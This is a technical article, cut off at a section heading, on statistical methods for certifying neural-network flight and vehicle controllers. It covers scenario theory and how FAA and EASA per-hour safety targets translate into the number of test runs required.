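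In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify controllers that use camera images to land an aircraft or keep a car in its lane. They sample 2,000 starting states. For each one, a verification tool computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach within the time horizon, given any images a generative model might produce along the way. They count the starting state as safe if every state in the set is safe. The guarantee assumes the generative model can come close to every real image.

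The Hoeffding lower bound on the probability of safety is the verified fraction minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). At δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000 starting states, the subtracted term is 3.0 percentage points, so the certified failure probability would be 3% even if the tool verified every state. The exact binomial bound would give 0.15% for the same result. Reducing the Hoeffding term to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million starting states, each with its own reachability computation.

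In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound because the pass-or-fail indicator in their validation has a small variance. They set a maximum allowable error for the network before training, then estimate how often the error stays within that limit over a whole closed-loop trajectory. If the result is not good enough, they enlarge the training set and retrain. The Bernstein bound removes the 1/ε² growth in the number of runs, but because each trajectory either passes or fails, the exact bound would cut that number by nearly another factor of three when no trajectory fails.

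Some testers choose Hoeffding's inequality because their runs do not all have the same failure probability. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tests three controllers trained by reinforcement learning on 256 random seeds and treats the outcomes as independent but not identically distributed, so its certificate bounds the average success probability over those seeds. At δ = 0.05, the slack for 256 runs is 7.6 percentage points, before any correction for testing several controllers. This slack matters less here than it would for rare failures, because these controllers reached the goal before incurring a safety cost in only 59 to 107 runs per test condition.

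The zero-failure test still works when the runs have unequal failure probabilities. If run i fails with probability pᵢ and the average of these is p̄, the probability of no failures in N runs is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this product is at most (1 − p̄)^N, so the usual 3.0/ε runs without a failure are enough to certify that p̄ is at most ε.

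### When the measurement is not pass or fail

The exact binomial bound applies to counts of failures, not to a quantity such as the fraction of an approach that an aircraft spends outside its permitted corridor. The looser Hoeffding-type bound is appropriate for such a quantity because it requires only that the quantity lie within known limits.

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this case. At each step, a neural network proposes a sequence of commands. A filter applies it only if the predicted trajectory satisfies all constraints and its objective value is at most slightly higher than that of a stored backup plan, and otherwise uses the backup. Within the model, the filter keeps the system safe however bad the network is, so the statistical question is how often the filter accepts the network's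 proposals.

On four simulated systems, including a quadcopter and a robotic arm, the filter applied 97.2% to 99.1% of proposals. Each episode still counts as one result, so Clement and colleagues treat the fraction of proposals applied in each episode as one number between 0 and 1 and bound its expected value with Hoeffding's inequality. They bound the difference in cost from the full optimizer in the same way.

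Even for such quantities, Hoeffding's bound is often not the best choice. Suppose that over 1,000 simulated landings the average fraction of time outside the corridor is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the true average is 0.059 by Hoeffding, 0.033 by Chernoff's relative-entropy bound and 0.031 by empirical Bernstein. Chernoff's bound still holds when results aren't pass-or-fail because, among all quantities X between 0 and 1 with mean p, a pass-or-fail result has the largest average of e^(s(p−X)).

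The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is useful when the tester wants the whole distribution of a measurement. After N runs, the chance that the observed fraction of runs below a threshold differs from the true probability by more than t at even one threshold is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). This is the same as Hoeffding's two-sided bound for a single threshold. Budde and colleagues recommend DKW for bounding the average of a cost or reward that builds up along a run.

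*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the inequality to a simulated Cessna that taxis by camera. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from noisy images, and a simple rule turns the estimates into steering. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and, after 100 metres, should be within 1 metre of it in at least 90% of runs. With t = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the inequality requires 381 runs, which took two hours. The zero-failure test would need 66 runs to certify the same 90% requirement. For a target failure rate of 10⁻³ at the same δ, the inequality would require 3.8 million runs and the zero-failure test 6,905.

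The aircraft missed the requirement. The 66-run test would have shown little more than that, but the 381 recorded distances can also be used to estimate how far the requirement would have to be relaxed. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues calculate that widening the band by 0.9 metres, to 1.9 metres either side, brings 90% of the sampled runs inside. Because the inequality allows the true share to be 10 points lower, the certificate for the wider band covers 80% of future runs. Certifying 90% with the same 381 runs would take a band wide enough to contain all of them.

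## What does scenario theory add when the controller was itself fitted to samples?

Widening the taxiing band until it contains the sampled runs fits one number to the test data, while training a controller fits thousands of numbers to its training data. In both cases, the samples used for fitting are no longer an independent test of the result. Scenario theory accounts for the fitting, so those samples can still support a guarantee about new ones.

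### Sampled constraints

The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi set out the approach in 2006, and Campi and Simone Garatti proved the exact bound in 2008. An engineer has a design with d adjustable numbers, the decision variables, which together form a vector z. The aim is to make a cost J(z) as small as possible while meeting a constraint g(z, x) ≤ 0 under nearly all random conditions x. The engineer draws N conditions and solves

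minimise J(z) subject to g(z, xᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The solution meets all N sampled constraints, but a new draw may violate it. Write V for the probability of such a violation. The theorem, which Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019), in *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*, apply to a car's chassis controller, holds for convex problems. A problem is convex if any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and costs no more than the same mixture of their costs. If the sampled problem always has a unique solution, then

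P^N(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

The engineer needs enough samples to bring the right side down to δ. A simpler count that is always sufficient is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

This is the same sum as for a test that allows up to k failures, with k = d − 1. Fitting d variables therefore takes as many samples as testing a frozen design and allowing d − 1 failures. The next table gives both counts in units of 1/ε at δ = 0.05.

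| Decision variables d | Exact condition | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 117 | 206 |
| 10,000 | 10,165 | 20,006 |

The dependence on d comes from the supporting samples, which are those whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. With two variables, for example, the best design often sits at a corner where two constraint lines meet, and removing the other samples would not move it.

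Suppose the engineer draws one more sample and solves again with all N + 1. The new sample violates the old solution exactly when it supports the new one. At most d of the N + 1 samples support the new solution, and each is equally likely to be among them because all come from the same distribution. The chance of a violation, averaged over all possible sample sets, is therefore at most d/(N + 1). The binomial sum also accounts for the chance of drawing an unlucky sample set.

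### One variable gives the zero-failure test

With d = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, so the condition is the same as for the zero-failure test. If the one variable is a threshold on some measurement, such as the distance from the centreline, the solution is the largest of the N measured values. Let q be the value that a new run exceeds with probability ε. The largest measurement falls below q only if all N do, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Choosing a single threshold from the data therefore needs no more samples than testing a threshold fixed in advance.

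Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use this one-variable form alongside the DKW inequality. Their variable is the distance by which to widen or shrink the permitted set, and they use another sufficient sample count, (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/δ) + 1). At δ = 0.001, this formula gives 126 runs for the 90% taxiing requirement, compared with 381 from DKW. For an image classifier that should keep its answer under pixel noise 99% of the time, it gives 1,251 samples, compared with 38,005. For a small network whose output should stay inside a ball 99.9% of the time, it gives 12,510, nearly twice the zero-failure count of 6,905.

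In the taxiing example, the scenario method widens the band by 1.25 metres, compared with 0.9 metres for DKW, but its certificate covers the full 90% of future runs.

### Why the theorem does not cover network training

A small neural controller may have 10,000 weights, so d = 10,000. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the simpler formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples, which would take about 630 years to simulate on one core at one second per landing. The exact condition requires about half as many samples.

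Even these counts do not apply to ordinary training, because a network's output is not a convex function of its weights. Without convexity, the number of supporting samples can exceed the number of variables, d. For example, suppose we want the smallest z ≥ 0, and each sample forbids one interval. If three samples forbid [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3), the solution is z = 3. Removing any one of them changes the solution, so all three are supporting samples, although there is only one variable.

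Zhang and colleagues use a different theory for networks, based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how rich a family of functions is. The theory covers any weights that satisfy every sampled constraint, however the training found them. The count is

N ≥ (4/ε)(ξ ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

where ξ is the VC dimension. For a three-layer network with 10,000 weights, their upper bound on ξ comes to roughly 450,000. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the count is then about 3 × 10¹³, more than a thousand times the convex figure.

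Both theories have been tried on the chassis controller, where each sample is an operating point of the car, not an episode. The convex version represents the control law as a weighted sum of fixed functions and fits 1,170 weights. A second fitted function, with 3,600 weights, limits how far the commands can be from optimal. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁷ for each function, the formula gives about 47,000 samples for the control law and 145,000 for the second function.

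On a million new operating points, the two functions violated their constraints at rates of 0.41% and 2.3%, against a limit of 5%. The second rate is close to 2.5%, the upper bound on the average rate from the d/(N + 1) argument, so most of the gap between it and the limit came from the simpler formula and the small δ rather than from the theorem. The network versions, with samples sized by the VC formula, had rates of 0.012% and 0.044% against the same limit. The VC count was far larger than these networks needed, although nobody could have known that before testing them.

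### Freezing all or most of the network

The usual approach is to freeze the trained controller and run a zero-failure test on fresh samples. No decision variables remain, so a network with 10,000 weights needs 3 million runs for ε = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10 billion. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2021) draws the same contrast between scenario or VC counts, which grow with problem size, and validation counts, which depend only on ε and δ. The drawback is that the fresh test may reject the controller, whereas the convex theorem guarantees in advance a low violation rate for whatever solution the samples produce.

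*Training with Hard Constraints* freezes every layer of a neural network except the last. The network is a certificate function rather than the controller, and it assigns a number to every state of a randomly disturbed system. This kind of certificate differs from the statistical ones described so far. The function must be at most 1 on the starting states and at least some value B on the unsafe states, and it must decrease on average along trajectories. If these conditions hold everywhere, then with probability at least 1 − 1/B the system reaches its goal without entering the unsafe states.

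The function is linear in its last-layer weights, so fitting them to sampled states while maximizing B is a linear program, which is convex. If the earlier layers or the controller were also adjustable, the problem would no longer be convex and the theorem would not apply.

The experiments used six systems with up to ten state variables and δ = 10⁻⁹. With 10⁵ sampled states, the linear program gave ε between 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.3 × 10⁻³ in under ten seconds. With 10⁶, it gave values ten times smaller in about 30 to 94 seconds. The 1.3 × 10⁻³ at 10⁵ samples is for last layers with 64 weights. The simpler formula would have given 1.7 × 10⁻³ for those layers, so the reported figures match the exact condition.

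A frozen function that passed a fresh test on 10⁵ states without a violation would have been certified at ε = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. But the pre-trained functions all violated at least one sampled constraint before the last layer was refitted. A refitted function could also violate its conditions on as many as 66 of a further 10⁵ states on average, and with 66 failures the exact binomial bound is again about 1.3 × 10⁻³. In this worst case, the scenario theorem gives the same guarantee as a second batch of samples without requiring that batch.

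The samples are single states, so these values of ε are not failure probabilities of the controlled system. A trajectory passes through many states and may cross a small region where the conditions fail. The stated success probabilities, such as 0.997 for an inverted pendulum, follow only if no such region exists.

### Discarding the worst samples

One extreme sample can largely determine a scenario solution. In the ball example, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues drew the network's inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. The scenario method could shrink the ball's radius only from 20,000 to about 16,200, because the largest of the 12,510 outputs set the limit.

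Campi and Garatti extended the theory in 2011 to let the engineer discard k samples and solve with the rest. With one decision variable, the condition becomes the exact binomial condition for k failures. The engineer could have discarded the two largest of the same 12,510 samples without raising ε or δ, because the exact condition requires far fewer samples for ε = 0.001. With tails this heavy, the third-largest value is usually less than half the largest.

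*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies the discarding bound to controllers that come with a map of safe starting states. The backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a vehicle will collide whatever it does. Computing it exactly means solving a differential equation on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. DeepReach instead trains a network to approximate the solution. The network gives each starting state a value that estimates how close the vehicle will come to a collision, and it also supplies the steering commands. The states with values above a chosen cut-off form the claimed safe set.

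Because the network makes errors, some starts in the claimed safe set lead to collisions. Lin and Bansal measure how many by drawing N random starts from the set and simulating one episode from each under the network's commands. They then count the k collisions and solve the binomial condition for ε.

Their main example has three cars that must avoid one another, described by nine state variables, with N = 3,684,118 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶. If none of the samples fail, this N certifies ε = 10⁻⁵ at this δ. Their earlier method could certify only sets in which no sampled start failed, so it had to raise the cut-off until the set shrank to a volume of 0.56. Accepting 731 collisions among the samples enlarged the set by 45%, to 0.81, but raised the bound on the failure probability 26-fold, to ε = 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

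Drawing more samples from a fixed set lowers its ε under the discarding bound, as long as the collision rate stays about the same. Under the earlier method, more samples uncover more collisions, so the failure-free set can only shrink.

The very small δ raises ε only slightly in this test. With δ = 0.1, the same 731 collisions give ε = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. The theorem applies to a set fixed in advance, so an engineer who tries many cut-offs and keeps the most convenient one is more likely to get a false certificate. With the very small δ, the total chance of one is still at most 10⁻¹³ after a thousand cut-offs.

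For a stricter target of ε = 10⁻⁴, Lin and Bansal retrain the network on simulated outcomes, giving more weight to starting states whose safety it had overestimated, and then certify the result. This raised the certified volume from 0.782 to 0.80 for the three cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a rocket landing. When no-go zones were added beside the landing site, the original network had no certifiable safe set, while the retrained one had a certified volume of 0.19.

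They also prove that split conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to predictions, reduces to the scenario approach. But conformal guarantees are often stated in a weaker form. If none of N runs fails, the usual guarantee is that a new run fails with probability at most 1/(N + 1), averaged over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn. After a million clean runs, this bound is about 10⁻⁶. There is still up to a 37% chance that a threshold fitted to a particular million runs has a violation probability above 10⁻⁶. Certifying that the violation probability is at most 10⁻⁶ at δ = 0.05 takes three million runs.

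### Counting the samples that shaped the solution

For non-convex problems, a later version of the theory replaces d with the number of samples that actually determined the solution, which the engineer finds after solving. Paulson and Mesbah (2020), in *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees*, use it to tune a controller for a chemical reactor. If k of the N samples suffice to reproduce the solution, then with confidence 1 − δ the violation probability is at most

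ε(k) = 1 − (δ / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)).

The formula follows from the zero-failure test. If the engineer picked k samples in advance and computed the solution from them alone, the other N − k samples would be a fresh test of it. A solution with violation probability above ε would pass them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). The engineer did not pick the k samples in advance, so the argument must cover all C(N, k) possible choices. It must also cover every possible k, and dividing δ by N does this.

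For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, one supporting sample gives a bound of ε = 0.0021, ten give 0.0089 and a hundred give 0.056. The convex theorem gives 0.0003, 0.0016 and 0.012 for problems with one, ten and a hundred variables. Dropping the convexity assumption raises the bound by a factor of about five to seven in these cases.

Finding a small supporting set takes a lot of computation. Paulson and Mesbah describe a search that removes one sample at a time, solves the problem again and leaves the sample out if the solution has not changed. With N samples, the search solves N problems, each taking up to N_max iterations, and every iteration simulates all the samples. That adds up to as many as N_max × N² closed-loop simulations, or 100 million for 1,000 samples and 100 iterations. They avoid this by choosing from a short list of candidate settings and simulating each candidate on each sample once,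 so that solving the problem again only requires looking up the stored results.

The bound is of little use for ordinary network training, because removing almost any sample changes the trained weights slightly, so k is close to N and ε(k) is close to 1.

### Reusing test runs and testing again after retraining

Suppose a landing controller with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ must complete 3 million test runs without a failure to meet a target of 10⁻⁶. About 30 landings fail. The team adds those 30 to the training data and retrains, and the new network handles them all. If the retraining repaired only those particular conditions, the failure probability is still about 10⁻⁵. The network now passes the same 3 million runs without a failure, but it would fail about 30 times in a fresh 3 million.

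If the new network depends on the test runs only through the 30 failures, the team can validly reuse the remaining runs to certify it. The supporting-sample bound on its failure probability is then ε(30) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.05, which is 130 times weaker than the 10⁻⁶ target. With fresh runs, the team can test for 10⁻⁶ again and still train on the 30 failures.

A team that tests many versions has to split the allowed error between them. With 100 versions and an overall δ of 0.05, each version needs ln(2,000)/ε ≈ 7.6/ε runs without a failure, instead of 3.0/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, one version takes 88 days of one-second landings on one core instead of 35, and all 100 take 24 years. The number of runs per version grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so most of the added time comes from repeating the test.

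A team that doesn't know how many versions it will need can give version m an error of δ/(m(m + 1)), since these errors add up to at most δ for any number of versions. The first version then needs 3.7/ε runs and the hundredth needs 12.2/ε.

Versions can share the same random draws if the team fixes all of them before looking at any results. Karg and colleagues prove this for M controllers that differ in settings such as the safety margin on their constraints. They allow the r − 1 worst runs of each controller to be discarded, and their sufficient count is

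N ≥ (1/ε)(r − 1 + ln(M/δ) + √(2(r − 1) ln(M/δ))).

With M = 100 and r = 1, this is again 7.6/ε, but one set of draws now serves all the controllers. Sharing draws matters when they are scarce, as with recorded encounters or physical experiments. It saves little in a simulator, because every controller must still fly every episode and generating a new gust sequence takes almost no compute.

Versions developed one after another can also share test runs, provided that the developers learn only that a test failed. The version that would follow each failure is then settled before the test begins, apart from randomness unrelated to the test runs, so the result for controllers fixed in advance applies. Once the developers look at which episodes crashed, as they normally must to repair the controller, the next version depends on the test data and needs new test runs.

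## How does a target per flight hour become a target per run?

The counts so far start from a target per run, but aviation authorities set targets per flight hour. The best-known is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. To apply it to a controller, the tester must work out how many episodes an hour of flight contains and whether the target covers the kind of failure a neural network produces.

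### Where one in a billion comes from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to comply with the US rules for airliner systems. Manufacturers list an aircraft's failure conditions, meaning the states that failures and errors can lead to, and grade each one by its effects. The grade determines how often the condition may occur.

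| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

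The FAA qualifies each figure with "on the order of". For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a calculated value up to three times the limit could still comply, because data on component failures are seldom precise. If the same allowance applied to a test, the target would rise from 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹, which would take one billion failure-free runs instead of three billion. But the allowance is meant for calculations from component data, and the guidance does not extend it to a statistical bound that already includes sampling error.

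The average probability per flight hour is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. Engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the condition on a typical flight of average length by the length of that flight.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up the rates of all hazards to check this total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

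The FAA uses "failure" to mean that a component no longer works as intended, while "error" includes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A neural controller that mishandles a rare crosswind is still doing what its training produced, so the fault is closer to a design error. For errors in complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned set of checks during development that are more rigorous when the possible consequences are more severe. The stated reason is that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Under this guidance, manufacturers don't have to show 10⁻⁹ for software by running it.

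Meeting the number is not sufficient for hardware either. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not count if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Asking for a test to show that a neural controller meets 10⁻⁹ is therefore a new use of the figure. One reason to ask for such a test is that development assurance checks a design against written requirements, which is harder when the design consists of trained weights.

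### From hours to episodes

Suppose a controller faces several types of episode. Type i occurs on average rᵢ times per flight hour and fails with probability pᵢ. The expected number of failures per hour is

h = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + r_m p_m.

For rare failures, this is nearly equal to the probability of a failure in an average hour. The sum holds even if the episodes influence one another, as long as each pᵢ is the average over the episodes that occur in use.

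If one type of episode occurs r times per flight hour and the hourly target is 10⁻⁹, the target per run is ε = 10⁻⁹/r. Certifying that target at δ = 0.05 then takes 3.0/ε, or 3 × 10⁹ × r, runs with no failures.

| Task | Episodes per hour | Target per episode | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, once per two-hour flight | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 billion |
| Emergency, once in 1,000 hours | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
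| Continuous control, in one-minute windows | 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 180 billion |

In every row, the runs represent 3 billion flight hours, about 40 years of the world's jet traffic at the current rate of more than 75 million hours a year reported by Katz and colleagues. The tester saves work by skipping the hours in which the controller does nothing. If each emergency lasts a minute, 3 million runs take only 50,000 hours of simulated flight. The continuous controller is always active, so its 180 billion windows add up to the full 3 billion hours, and shortening the windows would increase their number without reducing the total hours.

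### Averages that hide a dangerous phase

The landing target in the table spreads the risk of one landing over two hours of flight. On a ten-hour flight, the same arithmetic would allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned online article, compares two imaginary systems, one with a constant risk of 10⁻⁹ per hour and the other with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in the first half hour of each flight and none afterwards, or 10⁻⁸ per flight. Both average 10⁻⁹ per hour on ten-hour flights, which meets the limit, but on two-hour flights the second averages 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and exceeds it.

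The article bases its argument for averaging on the purpose of the limit, which it describes as keeping the chance that a given system causes a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours below 1 in 100. Only the number of accidents matters for that purpose, and an aircraft on short flights takes off more often.

The FAA rejects such averaging for failure conditions that occur only in certain phases of flight. It applies the limit to each flight and converts to an hourly figure by dividing the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The second system's figure is then 10⁻⁸ per hour on both aircraft, so it fails the limit on both. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* is consistent with this, defining the strictest level as 10⁻⁹ or less per hour of flight, or per event such as a landing. In May 2026 it replaced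 airworthiness criteria from the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima for Takeoff, Landing* (1999).

A landing controller whose failure would be catastrophic therefore has a target of 10⁻⁹ per landing under the FAA's rule. Certifying the controller takes three billion failure-free runs, twice the number in the table.

### When the trigger rate is uncertain

The number of test runs needed for an emergency controller depends on how often the emergency occurs, and sources can disagree widely about this frequency. The FAA lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification. It gives two for flight conditions that call for a stall warning: 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight from a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

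Suppose a neural controller has to recover the aircraft in these conditions, a failed recovery is catastrophic, and flights last two hours. The first figure gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per recovery, which takes 15 million runs to show with a zero-failure test. The second gives a target of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 6,000 runs.

Estimating the rate from a team's own records uses part of the allowed error δ. Suppose the team recorded 10 emergencies in 10,000 flight hours, and emergencies occur independently at a constant rate. The best estimate is one per 1,000 hours, but the upper bound with an allowed error of 2.5% is 1.84 per 1,000 hours. That leaves 2.5% for the test, which then needs 6.8 million failure-free runs instead of 3 million. With 100 emergencies in 100,000 hours, it needs 4.5 million. The two errors add because either a wrong rate bound or a misleading test result can make the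 certificate false.

Manufacturers can't always use the rarity of a condition to justify an easier target. The FAA normally assumes a probability of 1 for conditions that the aircraft is designed to handle, such as landing in very low visibility. The rarity of fog therefore doesn't make the target for an automatic landing system any easier.

The trigger also affects what the tester should simulate. If turbulence causes many stalls, the runs must begin in the kind of weather that accompanies stalls, because a test in average weather would measure the wrong p.

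### Cutting continuous flight into windows

Successive minutes of one flight share the same weather and aircraft weight, and each starts in the state where the previous one ended. This dependence does not affect the conversion formula, but the zero-failure test requires independent runs. Suppose a team simulates its 180 billion windows using weather from 100 randomly chosen days. If the controller fails only in weather that occurs on 1 day in 100, the test has a 37% chance of missing that weather and certifying the controller.

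Drawing each window separately makes the runs independent, but the team must then choose a starting state for each. If every window begins in steady, level flight, the test would miss a fault that builds up over ten minutes, such as a slow drift in the controller's speed estimate. The starting states should be ones this controller would reach in use. These depend on its earlier commands, so finding them generally means simulating the earlier part of the flight too.

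The simplest remedy is to treat the whole flight as one run. With two-hour flights, 1.5 billion failure-free runs cover the same three billion hours, and dependence between the minutes of a flight no longer matters.

### Sharing the allowance

If a controller performs several tasks, their combined failure rate must stay under one hourly limit. Suppose the landing controller also stops the aircraft after a rejected takeoff, which the FAA lists at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With two-hour flights, there are on average 0.5 landings and 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ rejected takeoffs per hour. For simplicity, this example uses the plain hourly average rather than the stricter rule for single phases. If the team allots half of the 10⁻⁹ limit to each task, it needs 3 billion failure-free landings and 450,000 failure-free rejected takeoffs.

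One combined test can halve both numbers. The team simulates the episodes expected in three billion flight hours, which are 1.5 billion landings and 225,000 rejected takeoffs, and certifies the controller if none fails. If the true failure rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test produces more than 3.0 failures on average, whichever task causes them, so the controller passes at most 5% of the time. However, passing the test limits only the total failure rate across both tasks. If landings never fail, the controller could fail in one of every 75,000 rejected takeoffs and still meet the hourly target.

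A network that lands the aircraft might cause several catastrophic failure conditions, such as leaving the side of the runway or striking the ground before it. Each has its own limit of 10⁻⁹, but one set of runs can test them all. Three billion landings without any catastrophic outcome show that the combined probability of these outcomes is at most 10⁻⁹ per landing. Testing each outcome separately would not reduce the number of landings needed, since each condition must still meet 10⁻⁹.

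A backup can relax the target much more. The FAA gives a hardware example in which a catastrophe requires two failures. If the chance that one part has already failed unnoticed is 1 in 1,000, the other may fail at a rate of up to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Suppose a backup fails to rescue the aircraft in 1 out of every 1,000 failures of the neural controller. By the same arithmetic, the controller then needs 3 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. The 1 in 1,000 has to come from situations where the controller has already failed, because the same severe turbulence might defeat both systems. If a manufacturer can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and a single failure must not lead to a catastrophe.

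### Simulated landings as evidence

Regulators already accept simulation as part of the evidence that automatic landing systems meet less strict targets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets limits on touchdown and gives the acceptable probabilities per landing.

| Outcome | All variables random | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
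| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far down the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The last column is there because an average can hide dangerous conditions. Suppose an unusual landing weight occurs in 1 landing out of 1,000. An average miss rate of 10⁻⁶ would still allow the system to miss the touchdown zone in 1 out of 1,000 landings at that weight. With the weight held at its worst value, the acceptable rate is 1 in 100,000. A separate rule for wind takes into account how often the worst wind occurs.

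At δ = 0.05, a zero-failure test of the 10⁻⁶ limits takes 3 million landings, and a test of the wing-tip limit takes 30 million. With one variable held at its worst value, each test of the 10⁻⁵ limits takes 300,000 landings. These limits are less strict than 10⁻⁹ because a landing outside the prescribed zone is not necessarily a crash.

EASA does not prescribe a number of simulated landings. A manufacturer could fit a normal distribution to a few thousand touchdown points and calculate how often a landing would fall outside the limits. Under that distribution, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ lies 4.75 standard deviations from the mean. This method needs far fewer runs than the zero-failure test, but it assumes the tail is also normal, and the manufacturer has no data there. A neural controller that behaves badly in a small set of situations could produce a very different tail.

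Flight tests validate the simulation, and manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings per programme. By themselves, 100 landings within the limits would show only that the probability of exceeding them is below about 3%. The aim is to test the system in the strongest steady wind used in the simulation. If that isn't possible, EASA may accept four landings in wind at least 80% as strong, provided the system shows satisfactory margins and the simulation matches the flights.

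Some requirements apply to the estimated failure rate rather than to a certified upper bound. The FAA landing guidance sets a success rate of at least 95% in a flight programme of about 100 approaches. Five failures in 100 approaches meet this requirement, although the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is then 10.2%. Certifying a failure probability of at most 5% at the same confidence would allow only one failure in 100.

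The guidance also supplies much of the nominal distribution. Its wind models specify how often headwinds and crosswinds of each strength occur, how wind speed changes with height, and how strong the turbulence is. In one model, the standard deviation of vertical gusts is 10.6% of the mean wind speed. A later variant uses 6.25%, because the milder turbulence seemed more representative of low-visibility approaches in simulator tests with pilots. A certificate therefore has to state which wind model the test used.

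### Encounters between aircraft

Collision avoidance resembles the emergency controller because it acts only when other protections have failed. Flight planning and air traffic control normally keep aircraft apart, and the avoidance system is most active during the final minute before a possible collision. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. At present traffic levels, that is roughly one collision every nine years, so the rate is based on very few events. It also reflects all the protections combined, so we can infer little from it about any one of them.

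An encounter model generates only situations in which two aircraft come close. The earlier estimate for the neural collision-avoidance networks, about 1 near mid-air collision in 10,000, is therefore a probability per encounter. The hourly rate of near collisions would be 10⁻⁶ if such encounters occurred once in 100 flight hours, and 10⁻⁸ if they occurred once in 10,000. Multiplying either rate by the share of near collisions that become actual collisions would give the hourly collision rate.

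Engineers don't need the encounter rate to compare collision risk with and without an avoidance system. They can simulate the same encounters both ways and divide one collision probability by the other. The encounter rate cancels out, provided that the system doesn't change how often aircraft come close. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it. Such a ratio can show that a new controller improves on the old one, but not that either meets 10⁻⁹ per hour.

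## When does plain testing become infeasible?

Flying nonstop, one aircraft would take about 342,000 years to complete three billion failure-free hours, and 1,000 aircraft would take 342 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) expresses the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as a chance of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours, so testing the limit in flight would take thirty times as many hours as the fleet flies in its whole life.

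### The cost of one run

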